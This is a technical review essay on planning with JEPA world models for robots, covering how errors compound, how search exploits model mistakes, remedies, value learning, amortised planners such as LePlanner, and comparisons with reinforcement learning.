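In their own experiments, they looked for the best design for a JEPA planner with a frozen encoder, varying one component at a time in simulation and on recordings from real robots. Their final design outperformed both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2's planner. For simulated navigation, a small encoder, a six-layer predictor and training on predictions two steps ahead were enough. For real manipulation, they recommend a large encoder, a twelve-layer predictor and training on predictions six steps ahead. They also tested V-JEPA 2's video encoder, but the best encoder in both cases came from the DINO family, which learns from still images. This comparison does not support LeCun's hope that video will teach a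 machine the physics it needs for planning. But DINO also learns without labels or rewards, so the result fits his broader case for self-supervised learning.

A recent challenge comes from policies that also learn to predict. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a policy built on a model already trained to generate video. DreamZero predicts future images and the robot's actions together. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. According to the paper, VLAs understand new instructions well but struggle with physical movements they haven't seen before, and predicting video teaches a robot how the world moves.

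DreamZero supports LeCun's third premise and weakens his case for the fourth. Learning to predict the world made a robot much better at new tasks, as he would expect. But the robot's policy outputs actions directly, without searching for a plan, and it learned by generating video, which LeCun advises against. A full test would compare DreamZero with a JEPA planner trained on the same recordings.

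### Tasks still out of reach

Planners trail robot policies most on long tasks. Maes and colleagues say LeWorldModel can plan only over short horizons, and in their Push-T tests the goal was only about an eighth of a typical recording ahead. Subgoals can extend this range, but robot policies have handled longer tasks. Sobal and colleagues cite a π-series model that learned to fold laundry after training on a large set of low-quality recordings of robots handling cloth. Among these planners, the nearest equivalent is DINO-WM arranging a simulated rope.

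Unfamiliar objects and fine control of orientation are also weak points. DINO-WM scored 34% on new shapes. Maes and colleagues couldn't accurately read a cube's angle from the latent states of LeWorldModel, PLDM or DINO-WM. A planner can't reliably turn a key or fit a plug if its latent state contains little information about which way the object is facing.

Goal images also limit which tasks people can specify. A single image can't specify that the robot should arrive gently or keep a cup upright on the way. PLDM's escape from its pursuer shows that a planner can use other cost functions, but staying away from a state is about the simplest objective after reaching one. For anything more complicated, someone has to write the cost function in terms of a latent space whose numbers have no agreed meaning, or train another network to estimate the cost.

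## When the planner exploits errors in its model

LeCun's fifth premise is that researchers can make the world model and the search good enough for real tasks. Even a fairly accurate model can lead to bad plans in two ways. Small errors build up as the planner chains predictions, and the search tends to pick plans that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Planning fewer steps ahead reduces the first problem, but searching longer for a plan can make the second one worse.

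### How errors build up

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $e$ in total variation. This means that the two distributions disagree about at most a share $e$ of the probability. Now imagine running the world and the model side by side with the same actions. At each step they part ways with a probability of at most $e$, so after $t$ steps they have parted with a probability of at most $te$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two runs that have parted can differ by at most 1 per step. When a reward scores the state reached after each of $H$ steps, the predicted total is therefore wrong by at most

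$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\,e = \frac{e\,H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the limit is 12.75 out of a possible 50. With 25 steps it is 3.25 out of 25, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some methods predict fewer than ten steps ahead.

The simple bound is too pessimistic over long horizons because runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) tighten it using the fact that the probability that the runs have not diverged after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$. This lowers the bound for 50 steps to about 10.9. For 200 steps, the simple bound is 201, which is more than all the reward available, and the tighter one is about 114. Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that picks the best policy according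 to its model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent picks.

Neither bound is very informative for a JEPA, which usually predicts a single latent state, because total variation treats a prediction that is slightly off as completely wrong. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that training on squared error brings the prediction close to the real state, which is enough only if value changes smoothly with the state. A one-millimetre error in the cup's position hardly matters in the middle of the table, but it can matter a great deal at the edge.

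*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error by distance instead. If each prediction is off by at most $\delta$, and one step of the model magnifies an existing gap by at most a factor $K$, the gap after $n$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{n-1})$$

If $\delta$ is 1 millimetre, the limit after 50 steps is about 1 centimetre for $K = 0.9$, 5 centimetres for $K = 1$ and 1.16 metres for $K = 1.1$. How far ahead a model can usefully predict therefore depends on the physics of the task as well as the model's accuracy. Friction tends to shrink small differences, while collisions and balancing magnify them.

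Model-free methods accumulate error too. As a share of the total reward, the simple bound for world models grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, and Jiang notes that almost every method that learns from single steps, including model-free ones, does at least that badly. For some popular model-free methods, the guarantee worsens with the square of the horizon. Assuming that the error is small for every action is a more serious problem for a planner, because researchers usually measure a model's error on recorded behaviour and a planner chooses its own actions.

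### How a search finds mistakes

Call the gap between a plan's true cost and its predicted cost the model's optimism, $\epsilon$. Then the direction in which a gradient planner changes its actions has two parts:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a), \qquad -\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

The first part improves the plan. The second makes the model more wrong about it, in the plan's favour.

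Suppose an agent is at 0, its goal is at 2, and the cost is the squared distance to the goal. Each unit of action moves the agent two units, but the model predicts one. The search starts with an action of 0 and increases it. As the action rises to 1, the true cost falls from 4 to 0 and the predicted cost falls from 4 to 1. At that point the true part of the gradient is zero, but the error part has magnitude 2, so the search continues. When the action reaches 2, the predicted cost is 0 and the true cost is back at 4. Carrying out this plan takes the agent to 4, and its next plan takes it back to 0. Replanning does not fix a consistent error like this one, just as it did not fix the constant wind.

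A planner that samples plans doesn't follow a gradient, but it can still exploit the model's errors because it keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose 9,000 plans would all end 10 centimetres from the goal, and the model's predictions of that distance have independent errors of about 1 centimetre. The lowest predicted distance would be about 6.2 centimetres. With 100 plans it would be about 7.5 centimetres, so the larger search selects a plan with a larger prediction error that ends no closer to the goal.

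### Ninety steps of search

Liu and colleagues measured this effect in their *CriticJEPA* experiments. They froze a trained three-level H-JEPA and ran its gradient planner from 720 saved states in the simulated ant maze. After 0, 10, 30 and 90 search steps, they executed the part of the plan that the ant would carry out before replanning, then reset the simulator to the same state before testing the next plan. They measured error as the squared distance in latent space between where the ant ended up and its current subgoal.

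The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, then barely changed. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the predicted error was about 6.7, less than a third of the real one.

They then tested whether the same model could at least tell good plans from bad ones. For each of 300 saved situations, they collected eight plans from each of three sources, had the model rank them, and carried out all of them. Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

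| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picks the best plan | Real error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked the results of its own search no better than chance, but it ranked plans from the other sources usefully. This contrast is partly expected, because a long search lowers the predicted cost of every plan until the remaining differences are mostly error, whereas recorded actions vary widely and are easier to tell apart. The model's picks from the recorded actions did worst because those actions weren't aimed at the goal. Still, the result shows that a model can be accurate enough to compare plans but too inaccurate for long optimisation.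 An error that affects all the plans equally doesn't change their order, but any error that varies with the actions affects the gradient.

The search was unreliable over whole tasks too. Its success rate on the same 50 maze tasks varied from 68% to 80% between runs, and 48% of the tasks had different outcomes in different runs. Changing only the random starting plans at the top level changed the outcome of 44% of tasks, and changing only those at the bottom level changed the outcome of 38%.

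### Sampling planners do it too

For a while, sampling seemed to avoid the problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which LeCun co-wrote, found that in a point maze the gap between predicted and real costs was large for gradient search and almost zero for CEM, a sampling method.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that this depends on the task. They ran CEM once per problem and carried out its current plan after every round of search. In a simulated room with a wall and a door, using DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. After 30 rounds, CEM's plans failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point in the search.

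They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including MPPI as well as CEM. Seven combinations no longer solved between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved before, and the other six failed on at most 8%. In the point maze, DINO-WM with CEM still solved all 50 problems, which agrees with the earlier result.

The wall task overstates the danger because its data were faulty. In the recorded images the agent moved two units per unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved one. The model learned both and underestimated movement in the positions by half, so CEM chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. But real data also contain such faults, and the model's error on held-out recordings had looked normal.

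Replanning also hides much of the effect of these errors. On the wall task, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. With this procedure, CEM succeeded 88% of the time by its second plan. When a robot arm had to move a cube, CEM succeeded only 70% of the time, even with replanning.

The model's output is little help in identifying plans that will fail. On the wall task, the predicted cost and the distance from the predicted end state to the training data were both almost useless for telling which of CEM's later plans would fail. By the distance measure, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as ordinary as a real image, because the search had selected plans that the model predicted would end at the goal.

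### Better prediction is not always better control

Planners often need more accurate models, but average accuracy is a poor target. Researchers train a model to predict the next step and then want it to produce good behaviour, but better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a model could improve its score by predicting the lighting better and still be no better at predicting when the cup will slip.

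Tian and colleagues recomputed the statistics that a released LeWorldModel uses to scale its internal signals, and its prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012. But planning success in the two rooms stayed about the same, at 76% compared with 77%, and the share of solved problems that CEM went on to lose rose from 7% to 10%.

Collecting data where the planner goes wrong does not always help either. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tested this by running the planner's own action sequences in a simulator and retraining the model on the results. Success with gradient search rose from 68% to 88% in the point maze but did not change on Push-T or the wall task. The researchers got better results by nudging the recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the model's error and training the model to predict the right outcome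 anyway. This smoothed the objective that the gradient follows. Success rose to 98% in the maze, from 76% to 92% on Push-T, and from 80% to 96% on the wall task. Gradient search then matched or beat CEM on most tasks in about a tenth of the time. The designer has to choose the size of the nudges, and large ones make the model worse.

Other researchers train the model for the decisions it will support. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods. One of them, from *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021), trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower limit on the reward the agent will actually earn. For a similar purpose, MuZero predicts only what matters for reward.

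Training a model to predict reward can also favor a false model over the true one. In an example equivalent to one of Jiang's, a coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right side and 0 otherwise. In the recorded data, the agent guessed at random. Training replays each recorded guess in the model and measures the squared difference between the predicted and recorded rewards. The true model flips a fresh coin each time, so its prediction is wrong half the time and its average error is 0.5. A false model in which every guess earns 0.5 has an average error of only 0.25, but it predicts that an agent who looks at the coin will earn 0.5 when that agent would really earn 1.

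Another drawback for LeCun is that a model shaped by one task's reward may lack what the next task needs. He wants a world model in large part because it can be reused across tasks.

### Policies exploit models as well

An agent that trains a policy inside a world model, as Dreamer does, also trains on that model's mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that such an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found signs of this with a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained without a penalty for uncertainty earned more reward inside the model than one trained with the penalty, but it also visited states where the model was less certain.

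Exploitation is therefore no reason in itself to prefer a policy trained in a model over a planner that uses the same model. However, engineers can test a finished policy for such mistakes before they use it, whereas a planner runs a new search at every decision and may exploit a new error in the model each time. A model-free policy avoids faulty world models but needs more real-world trials.

### Penalties and checks

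One family of remedies changes the planner's cost. An *ensemble* is a set of predictors trained separately on the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so the planner can add their disagreement to the cost of a plan:

$$C(\mathbf a) + \lambda \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[f_k(\hat z_t, a_t)_j\right]$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th predictor and $j$ indexes the entries of the latent state. If three predictors put the cup at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the variance is under 0.01, while predictions of 1, 3 and 5 give a variance of about 2.7. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that PLDM can include a term of this kind.

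Setting the weight $\lambda$ requires a compromise. In the robot experiment, a stronger penalty brought imagined and simulated rewards closer together but lowered the imagined reward. Ensembles also cannot detect a mistake that all their members share. On the wall task, predictors trained on the same faulty positions would probably underestimate movement in the same way.

Simpler remedies limit the planner's search, either by clipping each action to the range in the training data or by stopping the search early. Clipping doesn't prevent plans that combine ordinary actions in an unusual way. On the cube task, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range, and clipping them reduced success from 64% to 61%.

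Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check*, which uses a small network like the one in PLDM's action term to infer actions from consecutive latent states. The planner applies this network to its own predicted states and adds a penalty when the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same place, so the network recovers only the sum of the five. An earlier method that tried to recover each action separately helped less.

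They compared the remedies on the same 148 wall problems, carrying out one plan from CEM without replanning:

| Remedy | Success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Clip actions to the range of the data | 52% | Lower success on the two other tasks tested |
| Stop the search early | 56% | Trial problems to choose when to stop |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | Four more predictors to train and run |
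| Round-trip check | 76% | A small network and 0.2% more planning time |
| Correct the data and fine-tune the model | 82% | Somebody has to find the fault |

The check also raised success on the cube task from 64% to 79%, and from 70% to 81% with replanning. But it did not significantly help planners that seldom lost problems they had solved, and it lowered one such planner's success on Push-T from 67% to 52%. It also suits tasks in which actions add up. On a two-joint arm driven by torques, where they don't, it raised success only from 37% to 41%. Before using the check, an engineer should therefore measure how often a planner loses problems it has solved, which requires running many plans in a simulator or on a real machine.

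### Proposing plans instead of searching for them

Liu and colleagues changed where the plans come from. They trained a network on the same reward-free recordings to propose action sequences, given the current state and a goal. The goals for training come from hindsight relabelling of the recordings. At decision time the network proposes perhaps a hundred plans, and the world model only picks the best. A second version first improves each plan with five gradient steps, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original proposal:

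$$C(\mathbf a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert \mathbf a - \mathbf a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the plan. The results below are averages over three trained world models in the ant maze.

| Planner | Success | Computation per episode (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 131 |
| One proposal, with no world model | 44.7% | 0.25 |
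| World model picks among proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| The same, with five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Longer refinement did not help. In a test with one of the models, the success rate fell from 94.7% after two gradient steps to 90.7% after twenty, as the 90-step experiment would suggest. Refinement did make outcomes more consistent. With ten gradient steps, 22% of tasks had different outcomes across runs, compared with 48% for the original search.

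These results support a restricted form of LeCun's fifth premise. The model's errors led a long search to bad plans, but the model was accurate enough for choosing among sensible plans and making small corrections to them. This approach requires training another network for each world model, and that network can propose only the kinds of behaviour found in the recordings it was trained on.

That network is also a goal-conditioned policy trained by imitation. On the cube task, carrying out a single proposal without search succeeded every time, while H-JEPA's search with the world model succeeded about half the time. In the ant maze, searching with the world model nearly doubled the success rate of a single proposal. LePlanner, an amortised planner, goes further and trains a network to do the planning itself.

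### Updating the model during use

The remedies so far keep the world model fixed while the agent acts. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, updates the model during the task. The agent plans, carries out the first few actions, and compares the latent state it reaches with the one it predicted. It then takes one gradient step to reduce the prediction error over its five most recent experiences, and plans again with the updated model. The step changes only a few layers of the network, and each new episode starts from the original model.

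This is the fix LeCun describes, and it uses no reward. In tests where a round of planning took between 0.2 and 10 seconds, it added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per round.

The gains depend on what has changed. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the success rate with gradient search rose from 53% to 66%, and to 79% when the update changed the predictor's first layer instead of its last. The success rate nearly doubled with unfamiliar block shapes. When the agent's mass or damping changed, the same update to the last layers made little difference, partly because the frozen model already performed well. It could infer some of the change from the three frames it receives.

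Updating can also make up for missing data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded 28% of the time when frozen and 61% when updated. A frozen model trained on 16,000 recordings reached 44%.

On ordinary Push-T problems, where nothing had changed since training, success rose by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the world model and the search. So the method mainly helps with adapting to new surroundings. It may do less to keep the planner from exploiting errors, because a correction at one point doesn't stop the next search from finding an error elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not test it on physical robots.

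A single gradient step also cannot supply information that the encoder never learned to keep. Even with updates, the planner performed poorly when the block's colour was changed to red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the block from its target. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles to the edges of the images. LeWorldModel's latent states collapsed, and its success on Push-T was 1%, compared with 96% on clean images. When the latent state was split into a part that the agent's actions affect and a part that they don't, success was 87% with the rectangles but only 78% on clean images.

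Finally, the agent updates its model this way only after acting on a wrong prediction. That is a reasonable way to learn about a block on a table, but a robot that misjudges the edge of the table will drop the cup before it can correct its model.

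## Whether planning can do without reinforcement learning

LeCun concludes that RL should be used only to make repairs when planning fails. But a planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs an estimate of the costs that come later, and learning such estimates is RL's central task. LeCun's own 2022 design includes a network that learns to estimate these costs, and his group has since used an RL algorithm to train the cost that a planner minimises. His conclusion is easier to defend as advice against trial and error in the real world than as advice against RL.

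### Costs beyond the horizon

The standard MPC objective ends with a value estimate, $V(\hat s_H)$, for the costs beyond the planning horizon. Without it, a planner can fail completely. Suppose a robot is balancing a tray whose tilt $x$ doubles at every step unless the robot corrects it, so $x' = 2x + a$, and each step costs $x^2 + a^2$. The lowest possible total cost from a tilt of $x$ is about $4.24x^2$. Without an estimate of later costs, a one-step planner does nothing, because a correction raises the current step's cost and lowers only later ones. A two-step planner corrects just enough to keep the tilt constant, so it never levels the tray.

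| Horizon | Estimate of later costs | Tilt after each step | Total cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Doubles | Unlimited |
| 2 | None | Stays the same | Unlimited |
| 3 | None | Halves | 2.3% |
| 4 | None | Falls by 60% | 0.05% |
| 1 | $3x^2$ | Halves | 2.3% |

The estimate in the last row is 29% too low, but it still does the work of two extra steps of planning.

The control theorist Bertsekas (2024) uses problems of this kind in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* to explain why rough estimates can work so well. The best possible value function solves an equation. Planning one step ahead with an estimate of that function amounts to one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing it with a linear approximation. Near the solution, the excess cost shrinks roughly with the square of the estimate's error. For the tray, an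 estimate of $4x^2$ is 6% too low, but planning with it would add only 0.05% to the cost. A longer horizon improves the starting point for the Newton step.

Bertsekas treats MPC and game-playing RL, including AlphaZero and a typical MPC controller, as one scheme with two parts. "Off-line training" produces an estimate of later costs, and "on-line play" searches a few steps ahead and uses that estimate at the end of the search. AlphaZero's network can choose a move without searching, but the program plays much better when it searches, and Bertsekas concludes that the search matters more than the training. He adds that the system being controlled, unlike the rules of a game, can change, and that a planner can adapt if it updates its model.

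This supports LeCun's preference for search, though MuZero's Atari results show that search doesn't always add much to a well-trained policy. Bertsekas also points out that in some problems a long enough horizon gives optimal behaviour however poor the estimate of what comes after it. That result requires a correct model, which a chess program has because it searches with the exact rules. A JEPA's errors build up with every predicted step, so a planner with a learned model has more reason to keep its horizon short and rely on the estimate.

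The estimate doesn't have to come from RL. An engineer can solve a simplified version of the problem and use its costs, or simulate a known policy from the last predicted state, which Bertsekas calls rollout. If the known policy is stable, so is the planner that uses its costs, at least when the model is correct. But the engineer has to understand the problem well enough to simplify it, and rollout requires a policy that already works.

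### Learning how far away the goal is

JEPA planners already use a crude estimate of the work left after a plan ends. LeWorldModel uses the latent distance between the end of the plan and the goal, though this distance may not account for walls in the way.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, train the encoder to make this distance meaningful. They charge a cost of 1 for every step away from the goal, so the value of a state is the discounted number of steps left. If $d(s,g)$ is the latent distance from state $s$ to goal $g$, and a recorded step leads from $s$ to $s'$, the distance should match

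$$y = 1 + \gamma\, d(s', g)$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $d(s,g)$ and $y$, but weights overestimates much more heavily than underestimates. This matters because the recordings show random movement, which often takes a longer route than necessary. Suppose half the recorded routes from a position give a distance of 5 steps and half give 15. An ordinary average would be 10. If overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, the estimate is 6, which is much closer to the length of the shortest route.

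This method, implicit Q-learning, is an RL algorithm. Nobody has to label the recordings with rewards, since the program can check whether a state is the goal. Destrade and colleagues compared the method with standard JEPA training by prediction. All the planners used MPPI.

| How the encoder learns | Room with a wall, small steps | Room with a wall, large steps | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
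| Value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, with a distance that can differ by direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| The same, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The improvement in the rooms, where each method was tested on 200 problems, is fairly convincing. The nine-point gain in the mazes could be luck, because there were only 80 problems.

The last row fits poorly with LeCun's third premise, that prediction can teach a machine most of what it needs. The best encoder learned only from the value objective, and adding prediction to its training made planning worse in all three settings. The best system still used a predictor, trained afterwards, so its planning depended on a world model. Destrade and colleagues also expect prediction to produce more general representations and to handle randomness better. Their value objective favours the best recorded outcome, so in a random world it can assign a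 high value to a route that succeeded only by luck.

Learned distances are least reliable for faraway goals. With a discount factor of 0.98, moving one step closer changes the value by almost 1 near the goal but only by about 0.13 from 100 steps away, where noise can easily hide the difference. Destrade and colleagues suggest addressing this with a hierarchy of representations, which LeCun also proposes for long tasks.

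### The critic and policy in LeCun's design

In the 2022 paper, LeCun proposes a trainable critic to predict long-term outcomes with little use of the world model, which takes a lot of computation to run. A value estimate at the end of a plan serves the same purpose. The simplest critic predicts the cost at only one later moment, but LeCun also mentions versions that predict a discounted total of future costs, which would make the critic a full value function. The critic can learn from states predicted during planning as well as from states the agent has reached.

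The design also includes a policy. After the planner has found a sequence of good actions $\check a_0, \check a_1, \dots$, training adjusts a policy network $A$ to reduce the difference

$$D\big(\check a_t,\, A(s_t)\big)$$

The agent can then act without planning or start a new search from the policy's output. LeCun's reason is that the agent has one world model, which can work on only one task at a time, but can run several policies at once. He compares this to people turning a skill that once needed concentration into a habit.

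An agent with a critic, a search and a policy that copies the search has the same main parts as MuZero. The main difference is that LeCun's world model learns by prediction, while MuZero's learns from rewards and search results. This is a real disagreement about where an agent's knowledge should come from, but LeCun's agent still includes value learning.

### The time it takes to decide

Searching at every decision also takes time. PLDM was about 100 times slower than a policy in the two-room task and needed about 67 milliseconds per action. That is fast enough for a slow robot, but a drone flying at 108 kilometres per hour would travel two metres in that time. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds per action, which is too slow for tasks where objects move while the robot is planning.

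Amortised planners do most of this work in advance. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, train a controller that plans with LeWorldModel, whose weights they leave unchanged. Each plan covers 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the controller makes it as follows:

1. The controller reads the latent states of the last three frames and the goal, together with the recent actions, and outputs a first plan.
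2. The world model predicts the latent state after each block of the plan.
3. The controller compares these predictions with the goal and corrects the whole plan.
4. After three rounds of prediction and correction, the agent carries out the first block and the controller plans again.

Checking the first plan and its three corrected versions takes 20 predictions. CEM usually takes 45,000 for a plan of the same length.

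To train the controller, Bansal and colleagues take one moment in a recording as the start and a moment $q$ blocks later as the goal. If $d_j$ is the squared distance to the goal that the world model predicts after block $j$, the loss for a plan is

$$d_q + \frac{\lambda}{5-q} \sum_{j=q+1}^{5} d_j$$

with no second term when $q = 5$. The first term rewards arriving on time, and the second rewards staying there. The world model's gradients show the controller how each action affects these distances. Training applies the loss to all four versions of the plan, with more weight on the later ones.

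The recorded actions serve only to define a penalty for blocks of actions unlike those in the data, and the controller never learns to copy them. In a test on one task with an earlier loss, removing this penalty barely changed the success rate but raised the share of unusual blocks from 19% to 65%. The penalty therefore kept plans closer to the recordings, where the world model should be more accurate.

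The timing in the loss was essential. An earlier version focused on the distance to the goal after the fifth block, even when the goal was only one block away. Its controller solved 88% of Push-T problems when it carried out whole plans, but only 52% when it replanned after every block. Each new plan postponed reaching the goal, much as happened with the planners that Vesessook and Yang studied.

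Bansal and colleagues describe this with a simple rule for the distance $D$ from one plan to the next:

$$D_{n+1} = c\,D_n + b$$

The distance settles at $b/(1-c)$. With the earlier loss, $c$ was 0.579 and $b$ was 0.041, so the distance settled at about 0.097. With the new loss, it settled at 0.039, and success with frequent replanning rose to 94%. The term for staying at the goal reduced later drift, but changing the arrival time alone fixed the failures.

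The table gives LePlanner's success rates on 50 problems per task, and its speed relative to CEM on the same graphics card.

| Task | Success, replanning after every block | Success, carrying out whole plans | Times faster than CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100% | 100% | 49 and 17 |
| Push-T | 94% | 88% | 36 and 7 |
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 18 and 4 |
| Moving a cube | 82% | 92% | 9 and 3 |

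The first speed in each row is for frequent replanning and the second is for whole plans. The speed gains are far smaller than the 2,250-fold reduction in predictions, probably because a graphics card can evaluate many of CEM's plans at once and LePlanner's own network takes time to run.

The paper's headline figure of 98% for Push-T comes from the best of eleven sets of problems, and the average was 94.5%. LePlanner's advantage over CEM also depends on how often each replans. CEM solved only 34% of Push-T problems when it replanned after every block. When both methods carried out whole plans, CEM solved 90% and LePlanner 88%. With each method at its better setting, LePlanner led by two problems out of 50. Its lead was clearer on the cube task, at 12 to 24 points on each of six sets of problems. The strongest result is therefore that a trained controller can match a search with a fraction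 of the computation.

*LeFlow* (2026) uses one network to generate a path through the latent space from the start to the goal, and another to work out the actions between neighbouring points. The frozen world model then simulates those actions, and the planner ranks each candidate by where its simulation ends. This check matters because every generated path ends at the goal, even if no sequence of actions could produce it.

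### Whether training through a model is RL

LePlanner uses a predicted cost to train a controller that maps observations and a goal to actions. Dreamer similarly trains its policy on predicted rewards, and nearly everyone calls it an RL system. LePlanner would probably also count as RL under Sobal and colleagues' definition, which includes methods that train a policy with implicit reward information.

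There are reasons to classify this system as control rather than reinforcement learning (RL). The designer chose the cost, and the controller can follow the cost's gradient through the world model instead of comparing random attempts. It has no critic because its goals are never more than five blocks away. LeCun's narrower definition of RL is working out which moves deserve credit for a final result, and here the gradient assigns that credit directly. Unlike an ordinary policy, the controller uses the world model before it acts.

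Whether or not LePlanner's training counts as RL, neither of LeCun's main objections to RL applies to it, because it needs no real trials beyond the original recordings and doesn't estimate the gradient from noisy rewards.

LePlanner gives up some of the flexibility that LeCun wants from planning. Its controller has learned only to reach goals, so avoiding a state, as PLDM did, would require new training or a return to search. Its predicted cost improved for five rounds of correction and then got worse, so running more rounds doesn't turn it into a general search either.

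### Training agents inside the model

In their critique of LeCun's programme, Xing and colleagues accept that agents need world models but recommend using them to train policies by RL. They object that MPC must repeat its simulations at every step, which makes it slow to respond when the world changes quickly. It also usually plans no more than 10 to 20 steps ahead, because the number of possible plans and the model's errors both grow with each additional step. A search over whole sequences of actions often has to start from simple random proposals, and they doubt this will work for tasks such as customer service that mix short-term and long-term decisions.

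Their alternative is to let a policy act in an imagined world, calculate rewards from the predicted states, and train the policy to increase its total reward. This moves the heavy computation into training, so the agent can act quickly. They would still allow the agent to plan when it needs to. Their section on this question contains an argument but no experiments.

The objection about speed is sound, although amortised planners now offer another answer to it. The objection about the horizon is weaker. The MPC objective that Xing and colleagues criticise adds up costs only within the planning horizon, but their own formula for an ideal agent adds a value function at the end, and a planner can do the same. Their claim that RL has no limit on its horizon also needs qualifying, because a policy trained in a world model depends on the same imperfect predictions. DreamerV3 predicts only 16 steps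 at a time during this training and uses its critic to estimate the rewards after that.

The best evidence for their proposal is Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and two colleagues presented in 2025. It learned to play the video game Minecraft from recordings, without practicing in the game. It first imitated human players, then improved its policy by RL inside its world model. It was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, while the plans of LePlanner and most JEPA planners cover only a few dozen.

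LeCun could accept much of this result. Dreamer 4's world model learned mostly from video, needed recorded actions for only a small part of it, and let the agent improve without risky trials. His published arguments suggest two replies to the rest. One is that a policy trained to find diamonds has to be retrained for a different reward, while a planner needs only a new cost function. The other is that when the model and cost function are differentiable, the agent can follow their gradients instead of relying on trial and error, even in imagination. But no JEPA planner has done a task of comparable length, so planners have so far shown the advantage of avoiding retraining only on much simpler tasks.

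Planning and reinforcement learning also both need better world models. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 papers and compares learned world models with traditional simulators. It finds good progress in control and interaction, but in the learned models objects can appear or vanish without cause, scenes can drift during long predictions, and collisions can break the laws of physics. Only 6 of the 163 systems examined let another program query an object's state or physical properties while the model is running. Without that information, it is hard to calculate either a reward for reinforcement learning or a cost for a planner in a task such as keeping a full cup upright.

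### A race between control and RL

In 2023, Yunlong Song and colleagues compared RL directly with optimal control in drone racing. They reported that a policy trained by RL outperformed optimal control at flying a small drone through a course of gates. The policy trained for minutes on an ordinary workstation, and the drone reached 108 kilometres per hour.

"Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing: Optimal Control versus Reinforcement Learning" concludes that RL won at drone racing because it had a better objective, not because it was better at optimising one. The control methods first planned a path and then tried to follow it. If the real drone behaved differently from its model, the planned path was no longer the fastest way through the gates. RL trained the policy directly on progress through the course, and random changes to the simulated drone taught the policy to cope with errors in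 the model.

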